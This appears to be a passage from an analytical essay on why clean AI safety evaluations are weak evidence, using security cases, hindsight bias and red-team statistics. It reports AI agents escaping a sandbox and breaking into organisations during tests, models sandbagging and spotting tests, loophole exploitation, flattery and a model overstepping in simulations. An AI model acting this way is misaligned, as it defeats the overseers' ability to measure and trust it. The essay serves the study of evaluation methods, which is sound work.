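People who attack software also adapt. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year that Google had seen since 2021. Browser flaws made up less than 10 per cent of them, far below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger browser defences are working, but add that attackers may also have got better at hiding.

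The attackers who broke out of a browser's sandbox in 2025 went through the operating system or the hardware. On phones, the number of zero-days fell from 17 in 2023 to 9 in 2024, then rose to 15 in 2025. The rise was partly because some attackers chained three or more flaws to reach a single goal. The defences seem to have made attacks harder and pushed attackers toward other routes.

The cases also differ in how much a defender could recover. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days, and Apple released a software update that fixed the flaw that FORCEDENTRY exploited, but nothing could reverse the deaths of the Apollo crew or of the people killed in 2001 and 2023.

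A flaw can stay open for a long time even when a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) covers the annual data breach review from Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon looked at how 13,000 organisations handled flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers. The organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

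### The objection that these cases were chosen because they failed

Nearly every case in the table is there because something went wrong, so the table can show that careful tests sometimes miss important routes, but not how often they do.

Studying only disasters can also make ordinary habits look like causes. Suppose 80 per cent of organisations that suffered a disaster had an ignored warning in their files, but so did 70 per cent of those that didn't. Finding such a warning would then multiply the odds of a disaster by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. The cases include no figures for organisations that escaped disaster, so trust between groups and split expertise are plausible but unproven causes.

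Erik Dahl's comparison of successful attacks with foiled plots, which favoured precise warning and receptive leaders over imagination, partly meets the objection.

Foiled plots are also a selected sample. Researchers can count a plot that an informant gives away, because the police make arrests, but there is usually nothing to count when a strong door persuades someone not to try. A comparison based on known plots will therefore tend to overstate the value of precise warning relative to defences that work without warning.

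Some defences held when a capable attacker tried to get past them, as the Linux kernel's did against remote attacks by Mythos Preview. This is better evidence of security than a long period without a known attack, during which perhaps nobody tried.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on it, recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him.

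Fischhoff gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know, in an experiment reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. One account concerned a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating the outcome, which was different for each group, so three of the four read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

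| Outcome | Average estimate by students told no outcome | Average estimate by students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8 per cent | 57.2 per cent |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3 per cent | 38.4 per cent |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3 per cent | 48.0 per cent |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3 per cent | 27.0 per cent |

Being told an outcome raised its estimated likelihood in all 24 comparisons across the events, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts seemed important. Students who thought the British had won rated the importance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11.

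Asking people to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff told 80 students to answer as if they didn't know it, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who didn't know the outcome, the error was 8.7 points. A commission of inquiry has much the same task when it judges what officials should have foreseen.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's record of repeated studies lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* found a gap of about 11 points, close to Fischhoff's. But in *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated outcomes as less foreseeable after learning them, although their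 memories of their own forecasts shifted toward what had happened. The bias seems real, but its size and direction depend on what researchers ask.

In Fischhoff's experiments, knowing the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Someone who now thinks the FAA should have put the chance of a suicide hijacking at 30 per cent could correct for this by halving the odds, which gives about 18 per cent. The correction is crude and may be too small, since the effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

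Documents written before the event, such as the FAA's 1999 summary and Jericho Wall, are a better safeguard because they don't depend on anyone's memory. But investigators who know the outcome still choose which documents to take from the files, and they may overrate the relevant ones, as the students did with the officers' caution. The table may therefore list some routes as discounted when the people involved had barely thought of them. Correcting for that would make the cases somewhat stronger evidence that testers can't list every danger.

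### How many real intrusions use something new

Records of ordinary computer break-ins are a less selective sample than famous disasters. Verizon (2026) found that 31 per cent of breaches in its latest review began with attackers exploiting a software vulnerability, up from 20 per cent a year earlier according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, from a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, gives a similar figure for 2025, 32 per cent of the cases where investigators could identify the way in. The rest mostly began in familiar ways, such as deceptive phone calls (11 per cent), access gained through an earlier intruder (10 per cent) and stolen login details (9 per cent).

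Only some of the exploited flaws were zero-days. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, identified 495 vulnerabilities newly recorded as exploited in the first half of 2026. About 116 of them (23.43 per cent) had evidence of attacks on or before the day they were published. If the same share applied to Mandiant's cases, about 7.5 per cent of break-ins would have begun with a zero-day (0.32 × 0.2343).

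That estimate may well be too low, because Garrity counted flaws, and attackers can use one flaw against many victims. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days. VulnCheck found that 56.4 per cent of the 2025 flaws used in ransomware attacks came to light through zero-day exploitation. Using that share instead gives an estimate of about 18 per cent. Even if every exploit in Mandiant's cases had been a zero-day, the figure would be only 32 per cent.

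Attackers also keep using a zero-day after it becomes public. Mandiant's colleagues at Google found that at least four groups had probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP released a fix, and that six more did so afterwards. Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, estimated in his summary *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation began on average seven days before a patch was released, but he still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

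A zero-day is seldom a new kind of attack. Charrier and colleagues found mostly well-known kinds of error, with memory errors making up about 35 per cent. Attackers who use AI have also mostly relied on familiar methods. According to TechTarget, Verizon and Anthropic found that less than 2.5 per cent of attackers' AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. But Verizon's review covers incidents only up to October 2025, and CGTN reported that Verizon cautioned that rapid progress in AI might already have made its assessment obsolete.

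All these figures leave out break-ins that nobody noticed, and break-ins by new routes are probably harder to notice. Suppose investigators detect 80 per cent of break-ins by known routes but only 20 per cent by new ones. If break-ins by new routes made up 10 per cent of recorded cases, they would make up about 31 per cent of all cases.

The figures also depend on how well the victims defended themselves. Attackers have little reason to look for new routes while organisations leave most of the known ones open. A defender who closed every known route would probably suffer far fewer break-ins, but every remaining one would use a route the defender did not know about.

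## What the cases predict for AI evaluation

A developer who tests an AI system thoroughly and fixes every problem is in much the same position as a defender who has closed every known route. The cases suggest an argument about how much a clean result is worth to that developer:

1. A test covers only the routes that its designers modelled or that its search can reach.
2. Skilled and motivated defenders have missed routes for years.
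3. A more capable system can search where its evaluators cannot.
4. A clean result is therefore weak evidence about novel strategies, meaning ways of causing harm that the evaluators never thought of.

Even if this is true, testing can still be worthwhile, because ruling out the listed dangers lowers the total risk while leaving the unlisted ones as likely as before.

### How well the premises hold

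The claim about coverage is nearly true by definition, so the real dispute is how far a search can reach. A fuzzer tries inputs that nobody pictured. AISI's general alarm caught agents creating fake identities, which nobody there had predicted. Dullien's proof covered every message that an attacker with certain powers could send. In all three cases, people specified a type of harm or a set of powers without having to list strategies. The claim applies most strongly to a fixed list of questions and least to monitoring for any harm.

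The cases show that skilled defenders can miss a route of attack for years, but not how often this happens. In the attacks on states, somebody had thought of the route. The evidence from chips and software is stronger, and an AI model is harder to check than either. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that programmers write source code for people to read, while researchers know a model mainly by its inputs and outputs. If experts overlooked an arithmetic error in readable code for 27 years, they have little reason to be confident that they have found the flaws in a model nobody can read.

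The claim about capable systems can apply to systems that are not superhuman. Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw that people had missed, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox in July 2026 through a flaw the staff did not know about. But several of the other break-ins that year used methods as simple as guessing a password, which any tester could have tried. Evaluators can also use AI models to search. The claim therefore holds only where the system can search better than its evaluators and their tools combined.

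### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose evaluators send a model 300 independent requests for help with a crime, and it refuses them all. If it helped with 1 per cent of such requests, the chance of 300 refusals would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. The evaluators can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model helps with fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests. This is the 3/*n* rule that applied to Apollo's hours in pure oxygen.

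A rate just under that limit could still be far too high. If a million people made such requests, the model might help nearly 10,000 of them. Detecting rare failures takes far more than 300 trials. Anthropic's review of its cyber tests found six affected runs in 141,006. At that rate, someone would have to read about 70,000 randomly chosen runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

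The calculation also assumes the trials are independent, but people who write tests often produce many versions of the same request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey research. If the requests come in families of *m* versions, and results within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, evaluators should divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 300 requests are then worth about 88 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 3.4 per cent.

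The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested. Suppose 2 per cent of real requests are in a language the evaluators never tried, and the model fails on half of those. It will fail on 1 per cent of all requests, yet it could pass any number of tests in English. Unless there is reason to think the test resembles real use, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in real use.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test requests averaged 0.18 against one another but only 0.057 against the real messages. However, the real messages came from ordinary users, while test requests are supposed to resemble those of attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to use instead.

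### Kaur's evidential ceiling

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, defines the evidential ceiling of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift belief within a fixed testing budget. To calculate it for a clean result, Kaur compares a riskier model, which gives harmful answers at a rate *p*, with a safer one whose rate is half that. Every harmless answer is slightly more likely to come from the safer model. After *n* harmless answers in a row, the evaluator should multiply the odds that the model is the riskier one by

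((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*.

An evaluator might test a model with 520 requests, the number in a widely used set called AdvBench, after initially putting the chance that it is the riskier model at 50 per cent. If the riskier model's rate is 1 per cent, a clean result lowers that chance to about 7 per cent. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance falls only to about 44 per cent.

The table gives a simpler version of the problem, using Kaur's figures for a model with a known rate of harmful answers.

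| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 requests reveal none | Requests needed to bring that chance below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 per cent | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4 per cent | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9 per cent | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 per cent | 299,572 |

If testers can run at most 100,000 independent requests and the riskier model's failure rate is below about 1 in 72,000, a test with no failures cuts the odds that they have the riskier model by less than half. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger sets of questions and rely on other kinds of evidence. Kaur still considers such tests useful for common failures, for which a few hundred requests are enough.

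The same formula shows that, with 520 requests, one harmful answer should count for more than a clean result if the riskier model's rate of harmful answers is below about 1 in 750. At a rate of 1 in 100, a clean result is the stronger evidence. The riskier model would then give about five harmful answers on average and the safer one two or three, so even a result with only one harmful answer would point towards the safer model.

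Kaur then audited eight well-known evaluation suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 questions. Seven are large enough to meet the 5 per cent standard for a rate of 1 in 100, but none is large enough for 1 in 1,000. Comparing two models is harder. If one model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time and the other does so 0.5 per cent of the time, the suites have a 15 to 59 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A reliable comparison would take nearly 3,700 requests for each model.

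Kaur's audit was limited, because it took only the number of questions from each suite and assumed the rates of harm. One of the eight suites tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz, so neither tries to draw out harmful behaviour. The arithmetic is correct and, as Kaur says, dates from 1983. It shows what these suites could establish under ideal conditions, but real conditions are usually worse.

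Better testers can learn far more from fewer trials. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test set would need about 4,400 requests to provide as much evidence about a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers. But if the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model 85 per cent of the time, its failure lowers the odds by only a third. Kaur also warns that a hundred prompts count as only one trial if an expert adjusts each prompt to the last answer.

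These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, and evaluators would have to measure the real ones. For a known danger, such as help with a particular kind of weapon, they can run the campaign against a model they know to be dangerous and count how often the campaign succeeds. Nobody can build such a model for a strategy that nobody has conceived, so for novel strategies evaluators can only guess the most important number in the calculation.

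### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

Kaur's calculations concern how often a model does something harmful. In an earlier paper about what models are able to do, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. A model that breaks into a computer during a test has shown that it can, but a model that fails might have succeeded if the evaluators had given it different tools or instructions.

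In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows. When Project Naptime gave the same model better tools and procedures, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The evaluators could have repeated the original test thousands of times without learning this, because the flaw was in the method rather than the sample size.

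A model that fails easy tasks is unlikely to manage much harder ones, so the claim that tests set no upper limit on what a model can do is too strong if taken strictly. The claim matters most for a model that already has some of the necessary skills, because better tools, further training or a few examples might supply the rest.

Barnett and Thiergart were more hopeful about evaluating models for misuse by people, because evaluators only have to be better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of a model. Evaluators have some advantages, since they can use a version that has had no safety training or train the model specifically for the dangerous task. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer publishes it.

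A system that acts on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no evaluator brought out. It might also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test. Further training can sometimes reveal what it can do, but this requires examples of the task, and none exist for a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

Later evidence has mostly strengthened these concerns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests. It concluded that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In 2025, Sinha and colleagues wrote that misaligned systems seemed to pose very little risk or had misbehaved only in artificial scenarios. By August 2026, however, agents had broken into real organisations during tests, although the developers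 dispute how much the models' values were to blame.

Kaur's work limits the argument in one respect. Barnett and Thiergart wrote that failing to find an ability is not strong evidence that a model lacks it. But when tests under realistic conditions find none of the common kinds of failure, that can be strong evidence that the model rarely fails in those ways. The two papers are compatible if evaluators distinguish what a model usually does from what it could do with better help or a reason to try.

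### What developers do now

A developer that took unlisted dangers seriously would set aside time to look for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published in December 2025) checked whether developers promise to do this in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria, one of which was a process for finding previously unknown kinds of risk. Every developer scored between 0 and 10 per cent on that criterion.

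The median score for the frameworks as a whole was 18 per cent, so this was weak even by the industry's own standard. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". The other frameworks focused on a few listed dangers, usually cyberattacks and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

These scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. Anthropic, for instance, described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for work outside the frameworks because they couldn't tell whether it had continued. They also scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. The review is good evidence that no developer had committed to looking for unknown risks, but it is weaker evidence that they weren't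 looking.

Bengio and colleagues consider red-teaming more flexible than a fixed test, because people can adapt their attacks to the system. But they warn that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low, since red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access or time. Two competent teams could also reach different conclusions about the same system, because the results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and which tools the model can use.

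Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions, but that AI companies mostly use it to find flaws in a finished model. They would start before anyone builds the system, by asking whether it needs AI at all and how its parts might interact. At that stage, someone at OpenAI might have asked what else agents could do with a shared package service.

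The research literature shows a similar division. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about red-teaming AI and 69 about red-teaming computer systems. All the AI papers described attacks on an AI component, but none reported scanning the surrounding system or exploiting its ordinary software. None of the papers on computer systems described an attack on an AI component. Sinha and colleagues want the two fields to merge, because a real attacker will use whichever part is weakest.

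Others would keep AI evaluation separate from computer security, arguing that AI is different in kind and that security rules could hold back a young field. The recent cases give both sides some support. A conventional security team might well have found the faults in OpenAI's package service and Irregular's network settings, but would have had no reason to check whether GPT-4o flattered its users.

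### Whether AI safety resembles computer security

Most of the best evidence for the argument from the cases comes from computer security, so the argument is weaker if AI is too different from that field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Thiergart also worked, thinks the two are closely comparable. He gave his reasons in a fictional dialogue, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, 2017).

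In one example, a program accepts inputs of one kilobyte. Of the roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs, only 10^100 make it misbehave. If a billion random inputs arrive every second, none will make it misbehave before the end of the universe. But someone who understands the program may be able to construct a bad input directly. A design that is safe against accidents can therefore fail immediately against anything that searches for its weaknesses.

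Yudkowsky distinguishes two ways of preparing for that. People with "ordinary paranoia" imagine attacks and block each one, while people with a "security mindset" look for assumptions that might be wrong and try to do without them. To protect a file of passwords, an ordinary paranoid hides or encrypts it. Someone with a security mindset stores only a scrambled version of each password, which the computer can check a login against but can't turn back into the original, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in.

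Another of his examples resembles the shared company name that caught out Irregular in 2026. Companies used to send emails from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, assuming replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the name and received the replies, some of which included bank statements. In both cases people could have avoided the problem without predicting it, by choosing a design in which it didn't matter who owned the name.

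MIRI recommends that an AI system wait for approval before it uses a new ability, so that nobody has to notice the danger and press a button in time. In a sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky adds that a security mindset matters most for systems so new that their builders have to invent their own best practices.

In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputes the comparison, seeing no reason why intuitions from computer security should predict which approaches to AI will work. Thieves study a bank's software for weaknesses, but the process that trains a model is not an adversary. Pope adds that a security mindset would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. But he accepts that it would be appropriate once somebody had created a misaligned AI, because that system would be thinking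 about how to get around its makers.

The 2017 dialogue already contains a reply to the point about training, which is that optimisation, a process that strongly selects for some result, matters more than the adversary. OpenAI's training involved no intent to deceive, but it selected for answers that users liked, and some of those answers were flattery. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently looking for the answers to a test, and their search still led them to exploit a flaw that nobody had known about.

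Pope has a good point about how developers learn. A thief who finds a weakness keeps quiet about it, but a bad training method often produces visibly bad results, so the developer can change the data and try again. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update within days. Most of the agents' bad behaviour in 2026 also left records that staff could read.

Both men therefore accept that evaluators need a security mindset if the system they are testing is working against them. They disagree about how likely training is to produce such a system. A test that finds no problems does little to settle that question, because a system that recognised the test and behaved safely to pass it would produce the same result as a safe one.

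### What evaluators can do that other defenders could not

The best objection to applying the older cases to AI is probably that Israeli officers could not rerun the months before October 2023 or read Sinwar's thoughts, while people who evaluate a model can do something like both.

Repeating a test thousands of times reduces the effect of chance but doesn't introduce new conditions. Evaluators learn more by varying the tools, task length and number of agents working together, because OpenAI's message board could appear only when many agents shared a service.

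Inspecting a model could help more, because a sign of deception might reveal a strategy that nobody had listed. Bengio and colleagues report that monitoring a model's internal computations can be an efficient way to detect deception, but that the methods are not yet reliable. Other tools for verifying what a model will do rest on their own assumptions, so an evaluator who trusts one adds its assumptions to the threat model.

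Retraining lets a developer correct a fault once and copy the corrected model everywhere, which no army can do with its officers. But the correction may be incomplete. Sinha and colleagues compare many weaknesses in AI to the processor flaw Spectre, for which engineers can block particular attacks but have no general fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that tiny changes to a picture can fool image-recognition software, but have made little progress in preventing it.

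AI testers can narrow the gap between a capable system and its human evaluators. But they can also share the system's blind spots, especially if they are copies of the same model. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the tests cover the ways the system could fail.

Testers have another advantage that the argument leaves out. Finding any dangerous strategy is enough to stop a release, even if the system would have used a different one. Suppose testers have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding each strategy. If a system has only one, they will miss it 80 per cent of the time. If it has 20, they will miss them all about 1 per cent of the time (0.8^20). A clean result is therefore good evidence against many dangerous strategies but weak evidence against a single obscure one.

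The chances may not be independent, because all 20 strategies might depend on one idea that the testers lack. A chip tester who ignored timing would have missed every form of Spectre. Once testers find a strategy, the developer will fix it and test again, so obscure strategies are the most likely to remain when a test finds nothing.

### Predictions that could fail

Pessimists about AI often argue from old disasters and analogies, and critics have complained that such arguments can't be proved wrong. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which they say relies on parables instead of evidence. (Peter Barnett, who wrote with Thiergart, is a different person.) The three have an interest in the matter, since critics say their own work endangers the world, but their objection is fair. An argument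 from Pearl Harbor and Spectre should lead to checkable predictions about AI.

The numbers in these predictions are rough judgements, chosen so that the predictions can fail.

1. **New testers will find serious problems after a clean result.** Take ten newly released models whose developers reported no serious problem in some category. Give each to an outside team that uses different methods and has as much time and access as the developer's own testers. The teams should find a serious problem in at least three of the ten. If each model really had a 30 per cent chance of yielding one, finding none in all ten would happen less than 3 per cent of the time, so that result would count heavily against the argument.

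2. **Different methods will matter more than extra effort.** For the same ten models, a second outside team should repeat the developer's methods for just as long. It should find fewer than half as many new serious problems as the team with different methods. If the two do about equally well, the original tests were too small, and their designers' imagination was not the main limit.

3. **Old models will fail new tests.** A stored model does not change, so evaluators can go back to it. Take five models from 2025 that passed their developers' tests for some danger, and test them in 2028 with whatever methods people have invented by then. At least one should cross the limit that its developer set in 2025. If none does, the early tests were better than the argument implies.

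4. **Tests aimed at a particular danger will be the first to find fewer than half of serious new problems.** General alarms, outsiders and accidents should reveal the rest. A fair count has to include problems that developers caught before release, so they would have to publish their successes as well as their failures.

5. **Somebody will have described most of the missed routes beforehand.** In most of the serious cases, investigators should find a usable description, written before the harm, that had reached someone who could have tested it. This prediction comes from September 11 and Jericho Wall more than from Spectre. If it fails, and most of the routes turn out to be new to everyone, then developers need more inventive testers even more than the older cases suggest. If it holds, they could prevent many of the failures by acting on warnings they already have.

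Before any of these trials begins, the developers and outside teams would have to agree in writing on what counts as a serious problem. Otherwise a determined tester could always find something to report, and the developer could dismiss any finding as minor. The people who judge the findings should also not know which team reported them.

An early result fits the first prediction. GPT-6 Astra never overstepped in one of OpenAI's own tests, but outside evaluators saw it overstep in simulations. However, this is a single case chosen after the result was known, and the evaluators were looking for behaviour that AISI had already seen in July. A proper trial would name the models before the results were known.
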